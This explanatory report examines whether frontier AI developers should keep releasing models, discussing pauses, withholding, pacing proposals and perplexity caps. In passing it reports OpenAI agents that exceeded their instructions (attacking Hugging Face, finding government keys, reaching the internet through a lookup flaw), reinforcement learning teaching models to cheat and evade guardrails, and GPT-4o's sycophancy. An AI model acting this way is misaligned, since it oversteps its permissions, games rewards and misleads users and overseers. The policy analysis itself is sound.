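# Should frontier AI developers keep releasing models while becoming more transparent and accountable?

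## The stages from training to public release, and the positions in the dispute

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, are at the centre of the dispute, and Google, Meta and xAI compete with them. These companies decide when to start training a model, how to use it internally, and whether to let anyone else use it. For most of the history of commercial chatbots, companies made these decisions together because they generally trained a model in order to sell access to it, but in 2026 they began to make them separately.

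*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report by Madison Mills (2026), draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, which both companies had struggled to make safe enough for release. They said many employees no longer believe that anyone can release such models safely. The dispute is about what a company should do with such a model, and whether it should train the next one at all.

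### From pretraining to open weights

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went through the early stages between training and public release in the first months of 2026, and a successor became available to the general public in June.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters in response to its errors. The parameters, also called weights, are the billions of numbers that determine what the model produces. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a proprietary mix of public internet data, public and private datasets, and synthetic (machine-generated) data, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the company's documentation. The start of pretraining is the earliest point at which a company can hold a model back. Avery Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training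 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to secure its weights against theft and to improve alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend.

A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training, called post-training, makes it useful and shapes its behaviour. The model learns partly from worked examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks by trial and error and receives a reward when it passes a test. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a written constitution, which describes how the model should behave and why. Reinforcement learning has contributed to the recent rise in capabilities, but Mills also lists it among the causes of the safety problem, because a more capable model gets better at earning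 its reward by cheating, including by getting round a guardrail.

Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. During this stage, called internal deployment, employees use the model to write software, analyse experiments and, increasingly, help build later models. They can do all of this before anyone outside knows the model exists. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI models build more capable models, which then do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September that this was starting to happen across the industry and was the main reason AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer.

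The next stage was a limited release. Anthropic wrote that it decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because of the large increase in capabilities. Instead, it gave access to selected partners, including Amazon Web Services, in a consortium named Project Glasswing. The partners could use the model only for defensive cybersecurity, which means finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them.

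Mythos Preview itself did not reach general access, the stage at which any customer can use a model through an app or through a programming interface that connects it to the customer's own software. A new model did in June 2026. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of that model. Fable 5 is for general use. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's answers) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that these safeguards are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that they sometimes catch harmless requests. Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards removed, and at launch it was available only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

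A single set of parameters can be in general release and limited release at the same time, so "has the company released this model?" may have two correct answers. The two releases differ in who may use the model and which requests it will answer.

Some developers go on to publish a model's parameters. Anyone with suitable computers can then download the open-weight model, run it privately and train it further. Anthropic has not published the parameters of any of the models above. Publishing them reduces the developer's control, because it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. When customers use a model through an app or a programming interface, they never hold the parameters, and the company can tighten a safeguard, reroute a request or cut off a user.

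### Publishing information about a model

A developer can publish detailed information about a model without releasing it to the public. It usually does so in a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's 244-page card for Mythos Preview covered the model's benchmark scores, its skill at cyberattacks, a long assessment of its alignment and an assessment of its welfare. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published such a card without making the model commercially available. Readers learned what the company had chosen to test and what it had found, but only the Glasswing partners could try the model.

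Published research can leave outsiders in the same position. The Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers, had stood for more than 150 years when a mathematician at Anthropic proved it with the help of a research version of Claude that the company has not released. OpenAI, as Mills also reported, has used an unreleased model of its own to help solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Other mathematicians can go through a proof line by line. They cannot examine the model that helped to find it, or learn from the proof how the same model behaves when its developer sets it to work on its successor. (These results do lend weight to what the anonymous sources told Mills: whatever one makes of their fears, the companies plainly hold stronger models than the ones they sell.)

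### Transparency, governance and accountability

People on all sides of the dispute ask for more openness and more control, often as if these were one demand. In this report, transparency means that outsiders can see what a developer has built, how it uses the model and how it makes decisions. Governance means the rules and bodies used to decide on training, use and release, including a company's board, its written safety policy and a government regulator. Accountability means that someone outside a decision can demand reasons for it and impose consequences.

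A recent promise by Anthropic shows how a company can be transparent without being accountable. In November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, quotes the promise in full to deride it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Anyone can read how long the wait lasts, which models it covers and what it is for. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the access of an employee, and they may be able to see whether it keeps its word. But Anthropic chose the 14-day length itself and calls the arrangement an experiment. If it announced that the experiment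 was over, no regulator could order it to continue.

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk (reported by Andrew Stanton, 2026, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### The dispute in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the strongest models are unreleased, and developers' main commitments in the United States are voluntary. The best known is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. Alessandro Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Federal legislation has largely stalled and the states have led, though the Democrats, who take control of both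 houses of Congress in January, say that AI will be a top priority. Several heads of AI companies are also asking for slower progress. Amodei has done so twice since September. Dave Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI responded favourably to the first of Amodei's essays. In November, Altman promoted a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on development. Karpf is glad that Amodei admits commercial incentives can make the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially if the company winning the race leads the effort.

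Four positions have formed around this situation.

**Halt.** The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) describes the pause as a way to buy time and show China that an international slowdown is worth negotiating. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would want the United States to resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing to China.

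**Withhold.** According to Mills, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and researchers elsewhere are debating an option in which companies would use future frontier models only internally, and outsiders might benefit from them through particular products in fields such as science and mathematics. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". No named person has put forward the case for keeping the strongest models inside the companies.

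In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth in capabilities while training continues. He considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He proposes legislation based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (in which models improve themselves without human involvement), and a moderated rate of progress across the industry. The government could block training and internal deployment under such a law, as well as commercial releases.

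**Keep releasing, under stricter conditions.** The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, fears that the leading companies will stop releasing models close to the ones they use themselves. He would forbid developers to use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the earlier model for at least 90 days. He does not ask companies to release every model, and he accepts that they need time to build safeguards first.

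Amodei's position depends on his belief that careful developers and sensible laws can make the risks of AI "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and the AI Futures Project disagrees with him on the same point. Lifland thinks that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. People who expect a year or two of extra work to solve the safety problems have good reason to prefer pacing, but delays of a few weeks will seem of little use to those who expect the problems to take much longer.

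Amodei, Patel and Lifland do agree on requiring a waiting period between training a model and using it to build better ones. Amodei suggests that the law begin with 60 to 90 days, Patel would add public release as a condition, and Lifland would make the wait longer. They differ over how much time such steps gain. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The six-week delay to pretraining, with research continuing in the meantime, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates come from a forecasting model, and Lifland suspects that the two-to-three-day figure is a little too low. Even so, they are a reason to consider which activity a delay interrupts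 before considering its length.

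## What a halt to development stops, and what withholding a model stops

A developer can stop at any stage between pretraining and publication while continuing its other work. It can delay a new pretraining run but keep improving its existing models, stop all training but keep selling existing models, or forbid its researchers to use a model for AI research while other staff use it for everything else. It can also continue all of this but withhold the finished model from the public, sell access without publishing the weights, or keep its training methods secret.

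The table covers a single developer taking only one of these steps. "Partly" means that the step either keeps a danger from growing or closes one route but leaves another open.

| What the developer stops | Misuse by outsiders | Theft of the model | Harm from the model inside the company | Faster successors | Copying by rivals | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pretraining | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Leaves | Leaves |
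| All further training | Partly | Partly | Partly | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves |
| Internal use for AI research | Leaves | Leaves | Partly | Reduces | Leaves | Partly |
| Outside access | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Worsens |
| Publishing the weights | Partly | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Partly | Worsens |
| Publishing the methods | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Partly | Worsens |

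Stopping training, or the use of models in AI research, affects which models will exist, while withholding a model by stopping access or publication affects who can reach one that already exists. Withholding therefore does little about theft, since someone who copies the weights from the company's servers doesn't need a customer account. It also doesn't help if the model damages the company's own systems or speeds up work on its successor. It does prevent most misuse by outsiders, and it keeps rivals from training their own models on the model's answers. However, it also means that only the company and its chosen partners can use the model.

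A halt to training leaves different risks in place. Customers can still misuse the models already on sale, thieves can still steal them, and staff still work with them every day. The halt keeps those risks from growing, but only at the companies that observe it.

Anthropic has done both. In the spring of 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and continued training. In November it postponed a pretraining run while it kept selling its existing models.

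### Withholding a model while research goes on

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of passable prose. The company declined to publish the largest version because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Instead it published a much smaller version and a paper on the method. It released intermediate versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI called this a staged release. Research continued throughout, and in May 2020 the company presented GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

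OpenAI withheld the weights but explained how the model worked. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University used that explanation to train a model of the same size for roughly $50,000 in computing, and published it. OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months, but the public lacked an equivalent for only about six of them. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which may mean that the caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

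The GPT-2 precedent is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. A frontier model now costs far too much for two researchers to reproduce, so a company that withholds one can expect more time before anyone else has a comparable model. The company can also use the withheld model to help build the next one, whereas GPT-2 could not help anyone build GPT-3 and went mostly unused while OpenAI kept it from the public.

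### Interrupting training

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the best-known call for a halt, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on developers to use the time to agree on shared safety protocols, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. The letter did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, which had come out that month, whereas with GPT-2 OpenAI had initially withheld the full model but continued development. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no leading developer paused.

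Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His argument against a pause in 2023 is reasonable for alignment research but weaker for legislation, because he also counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of going slower, and legislators could have used that time in 2023 too.

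Anthropic's delay in late 2026 was narrower than the pause in the letter. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. He calls six weeks very substantial because usually no more than a few months separate the leading American companies from one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. He also said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

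The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay would set dangerous capabilities back by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks without pretraining. The figure is so low because Lifland assumes that research and development continue. Anthropic's staff can keep improving existing models through post-training, and what they learn by January should make the postponed run better than a November run would have been. The group judges the delay by its effect on pacing, which its paper *How to pace the US frontier* defines as controlling when AIs above a given level of capability appear in a given jurisdiction. By that measure, Anthropic gained very little.

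Amodei's stated purpose, though, was mainly to improve security and alignment. Nobody can steal weights that do not exist yet, so if Anthropic does improve its security before January, the delay will have been useful even if the dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this is happening. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that a false public statement of this kind would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward.

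OpenAI has twice halted a different stage of its work, development. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company first did so in July, after its agents carried out a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. It announced the second halt in September, hours after disclosing that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case the agents found developer keys for a Department of Education site, and in another they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, and that experimental models had reached outside services by exploiting a flaw in the system that looks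 up internet addresses. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with tighter security and no internet access during training.

The eleven-day September pause was much shorter than six weeks, but it better addressed the immediate danger. The agents had misbehaved during training and internal use, and postponing the next pretraining run would have left them running. The weakness of such pauses is that the company decides when they begin and when it has done enough. In early September Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns up to then were a good first step. He wanted pacing to be predictable and verifiable across the industry, and he thought serious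 preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

### The case for a halt

The AI Futures Project wants a pause because it expects the safety problems to take many years to solve. The companies plan to use AI to speed up that work, but Lifland calls those plans nebulous. The group's main aim is to prevent anyone from developing AI that could destroy humanity until people know how to build it safely. If that takes many years, a slowdown of a few months would delay unsafe AI without preventing it.

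Häggström makes a similar point by describing a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In his analogy, Amodei proposes slowing to about 50, a figure Häggström changed to 85 after reading the November essay. Häggström says the driver has to stop. The analogy is persuasive if slowing down doesn't improve visibility. Amodei's case depends on visibility improving, because he expects the time gained to go into research that shows where the edge is. Which of them is right depends on how fast alignment research can progress on existing models, and nobody has good evidence about that.

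The essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* calls for any one leading company to close without waiting for governments, and to announce that it does not know how to make its product safe. The author argues that governments could hardly ignore a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars that closed itself for fear of human extinction, and that its rivals would see that coordination might be possible. This is a reply to the claim companies often make that if they stop, someone else will build the same thing. The author doubts that a shutdown would by itself produce regulation or an industry-wide slowdown, but thinks it more likely to help than racing ahead with some safety research on the side.

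Readers of the essay raised three practical difficulties: people might think the company was making excuses for having lost the race, a less scrupulous rival could advertise itself as the firm that had solved the problem, and the government might demand the weights and give them to another contractor. As a fallback, the author suggests that the company could spend its whole budget on safety research and international coordination until the money ran out. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, which could fund that work for some time, although shareholders presumably wanted the money spent differently. A reader suggested a less drastic option, in which the company stops training more capable models but keeps serving the ones it has. It would keep its income and some capacity for safety research without advancing the frontier. However, the essay's argument relies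 on the announcement being startling, and this one would be less so.

### Rivals, benefits and feasibility

Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The shutdown essay asks companies that make such promises what conditions would make them stop and how anyone would know those conditions had arrived, and Amodei answers neither question in that remark.

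The argument about rivals takes one form for companies and another for countries. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, put rough numbers on the company version. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic reaches the most powerful AI first and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. But the comparison leaves out the main hope of shutdown supporters, that stopping might cause everyone to slow down. If *p* is the chance that a shutdown brings about a general slowdown, and such a slowdown made success certain, the chance of success after a shutdown would be *p* + 0.6(1 − *p*). That exceeds 0.8 only when *p* is above one half, and the shutdown essay does not claim anything near that. If Anthropic's being first is worth only five percentage points, so that the competitor's figure is 75%, *p* need only exceed one fifth. The numbers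 are guesses, but they show how much the argument for staying in the race depends on a company's confidence that it is safer than its competitors.

Amodei also argues that a responsible company can influence its rivals by example. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", rivals copy the company's practices so as not to lose recruits and customers, and he thinks this works best when the company is in the lead. The shutdown essay's author also expects a good example to spread, but thinks the example should be refusing to build rather than building carefully.

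Whether a country can halt development and keep its lead depends on how long the halt lasts. If the United States is six to twelve months ahead of China, it could stop for three months and still be ahead, provided that China did not steal the leading models in the meantime, but it could not stop for five years. Lifland accepts this, which is why his group would resume development if negotiations with China failed. He and Amodei disagree about whether to give up part of the American lead at the start in the hope of an agreement. Amodei also wants talks with China, but he stresses how hard it would be to verify that either side was keeping its word.

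Amodei has a personal reason to dislike delaying AI's benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A halt to training would leave scientists with the models they already use, but it would delay whatever better models would have found. People who died in the meantime would never benefit from those discoveries. This is a strong objection to an indefinite halt and a weaker one to a halt of a few months. Withholding models could also do medical harm, and do it sooner, if the models that nobody outside can use are the ones that would help.

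Calling a halt "infeasible" is fair as a description of American politics in late 2026. Condon reported that after meeting Xi Jinping in September, Donald Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although the two had agreed to share information about AI dangers. But political feasibility can change quickly, and what the heads of the leading companies say they would accept can help change it.

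A more awkward objection is that a campaign for a full halt may win only part of one. Suppose a government bans large pretraining runs for a year but leaves post-training, algorithm research and chip production alone. When the ban ends, developers can apply a year of saved-up improvements at once, and progress may be faster than if nobody had stopped. Specialists call this saved-up progress an overhang. A poorly enforced ban would also hold back conscientious companies while others carried on. Legislation with broad public support would carry less of this risk than an order that the next president could cancel. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, reply that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, and that this makes a delay harmful on balance only if the later burst does more damage than the extra time does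 good. If the limits stay in place, or governments lift them gradually, there may be no burst.

### Halts that depend on test results

People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree to pause development when test results meet set conditions. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out a five-step scheme for this. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers are notified and pause related work. The companies then analyse the capability and put precautions in place. They resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. People who think the danger is remote can accept this scheme because they do not expect models to fail the tests.

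The scheme has a timing problem because a test can reveal a dangerous capability only in a model that already exists, and by then someone could steal its weights from a server. Evaluators also have to know what to look for. Competitors that jointly agree to stop work may face legal obstacles too. Amodei says that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support.

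His own proposed legislation, Ortutay reported, would slow development by blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but would rather pace development by capping the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Blocking models requires someone to judge whether safeguards are good enough for a given level of capability, and he thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes about those judgments. Computing power is easier to measure, but a cap would apply regardless of how dangerous a particular model is, and would slow harmless research too.

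### OpenAI's proposed limits and perplexity

OpenAI's November 2026 proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for continuing to build more capable AI while setting numerical limits on how far it may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

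The number is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If there are *N* tokens and the model gave the actual ones probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, then

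perplexity = exp[−(ln *q*₁ + ln *q*₂ + … + ln *q*ₙ) / *N*].

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, as if the model had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. A better model gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625, so the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity, cross-entropy or loss. It is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

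OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify publishing them. The test text was OpenAI's internal source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German summary, lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that produced major results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects new abilities that will change the field to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know which abilities. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, that range is a perplexity of about 2, like that of the better model in the example.

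He argues that tests of particular skills go out of date within months because models soon get nearly everything right, while perplexity has remained the same measure for years and has reliably signalled new abilities. He wants developers to agree not to go below a given perplexity until work on understanding and monitoring models reaches a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He considers this urgent because of what he saw in mathematics, where solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread soon after OpenAI switched to a model at around 0.76. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring could keep up.

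Pachocki also lists the measure's weaknesses. Each company uses its own data, so the figures are not comparable. The number does not measure what a model can do. Nobody knows how low it can go, and near the floor a small improvement might mean a large gain in ability. It also misses everything that happens after pretraining. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the measure does not always favour the more accurate of two models. Suppose one model gives every correct token a probability of 51%. It always ranks the right token first, and its perplexity is 1.96. Another model gives the correct token 99% half the time, and the other half it gives the correct token 40% and a wrong one 60%. It is wrong half the time, yet it has the better perplexity, 1.59.

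### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning and a limit on loss alone would give companies a reason to get more out of that stage instead.

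There is good evidence for the first objection. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and only then began to fall quickly. A ban on better pretraining in 2023 would not have prevented most of the company's progress up to late 2025. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that lawmakers in several countries were relying on the assumption that more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs.

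Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on a general capabilities index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov says it is far from certain that the result carries over, and developers under a cap would presumably put more effort into post-training. Still, halving the speed of progress would be a much larger change than anything the companies have done so far.

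Larsen and colleagues point out that companies could also game the measure. For example, a very capable model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, so it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would spot that at once but might miss a subtler trick, and a company that changed how it divides text into tokens might not be cheating. Larsen and colleagues think that competent auditors could catch the worst cases, and that a third party could fairly easily assemble a common dataset for comparing companies. They also worry that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find its own ways to advance under the limit. They would still adopt the limit, preferably with restrictions on research into better pretraining methods, and later extend it to other kinds of training.

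That extension would help with Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning, which can also teach models to cheat. If a cap on pretraining led companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, they might reach the same capabilities somewhat later, but with worse-behaved models. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries that companies could use the interval to find better ways to train.

Larsen and colleagues make their support conditional on a reasonable third party judging whether companies are keeping to the limit. OpenAI has not proposed such a third party. Constantin points out that its post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies observe it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

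## What public release gives outsiders, and what it risks

OpenAI and Anthropic measured the perplexity of their own models, and nobody outside the companies can repeat the measurements. But when a company sells access to a model, outsiders can check a lot for themselves. They can give it problems its developer never thought of, compare it with rival models and publish results the developer dislikes. Some will also try to use it to break into computers. Much of the public evidence about what release and restriction achieve comes from Anthropic's attempt in 2026 to get a model with unusual hacking ability to defenders before attackers had anything like it.

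### The argument for gradual deployment

In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model until it had some evidence that release would do little harm. But in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT launched, Altman argued that OpenAI should instead put each more powerful system into use and learn from running it, because a company that waited until it had built something extremely powerful might get only one chance to handle it correctly. He said smaller steps would also give the public and lawmakers time to see the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, and to write rules. OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment.

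The argument depends on each model resembling the next. Users who run into this year's faults help make the next model safer if those faults are milder versions of next year's, but a dangerous ability that arrives suddenly has no milder version to learn from. In a March 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI said it had come to see progress towards very capable AI as continuous, and that its caution over GPT-2 belonged to an older view in which one sudden jump would change everything. It added that if a model's risks came to outweigh its benefits, it might restrict the model to trusted users or controlled settings, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating much the same idea in late 2026.

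OpenAI has since planned a restricted launch. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* quotes a report that Altman told employees GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of business customers because the federal government had asked for that.

### Faults that users found

A company's own tests cover only what its staff thought to test. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Within days users were posting conversations in which it praised absurd business plans and applauded people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the rollout. It later said that its automated evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users in a comparison test had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's manner felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy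 (telling people what they want to hear) and went ahead. It partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Afterwards it added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

A small comparison test was a poor way to catch this fault, because flattered users are usually satisfied. It became obvious when thousands of people compared their conversations. Still, OpenAI's testers had partly noticed it beforehand, so the company could have avoided the episode by listening to them.

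Grok, xAI's chatbot, is a less helpful case for supporters of release. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X for about 16 hours. Users noticed at once. xAI apologised and traced the behaviour to a change in Grok's instructions, some of which told it to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. The company removed those instructions and published the new ones. The fault lay largely in how xAI had connected the model to X. If xAI had kept the model private, it would have had no strangers' posts to imitate, so release created much of the problem.

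### Awareness and use

In their June 2026 essay *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez worry that policymakers cannot write good rules while almost everyone who understands frontier models works for the companies. Outside evaluations help, but the company still decides who gets access, what they may examine and how much they may publish. Asawa and Gonzalez want well-funded public-interest institutions that do frontier research themselves and share what they learn with care. They don't conclude that companies should release everything.

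Patel expects releases to make the public and governments pay attention to AI, but Mythos Preview got governments' attention when almost nobody could use it. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the risks, and by early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). But the officials had little to go on besides Anthropic's description and a few outside tests. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called the model a real technical advance and complained of "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". Officials are likely to understand a restricted model less well than one that their own staff and advisers use every day.

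The more ordinary benefit of release is that people can use the model for their own work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) relays a report from the payments firm Stripe that Fable 5 migrated a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic's own protein designers said that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster, and nine of their 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. These examples come from the company selling the models, but if they are even roughly right, a company that withholds such a model also prevents other people from doing a lot of work.

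### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained why the company would not sell the model to everyone. In a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Without human guidance, it had found nearly all of the flaws that Anthropic described in detail. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

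Anthropic expected other developers, including some who would be less careful, to reach the same ability before long, so it intended Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. It wanted ordinary users to have models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

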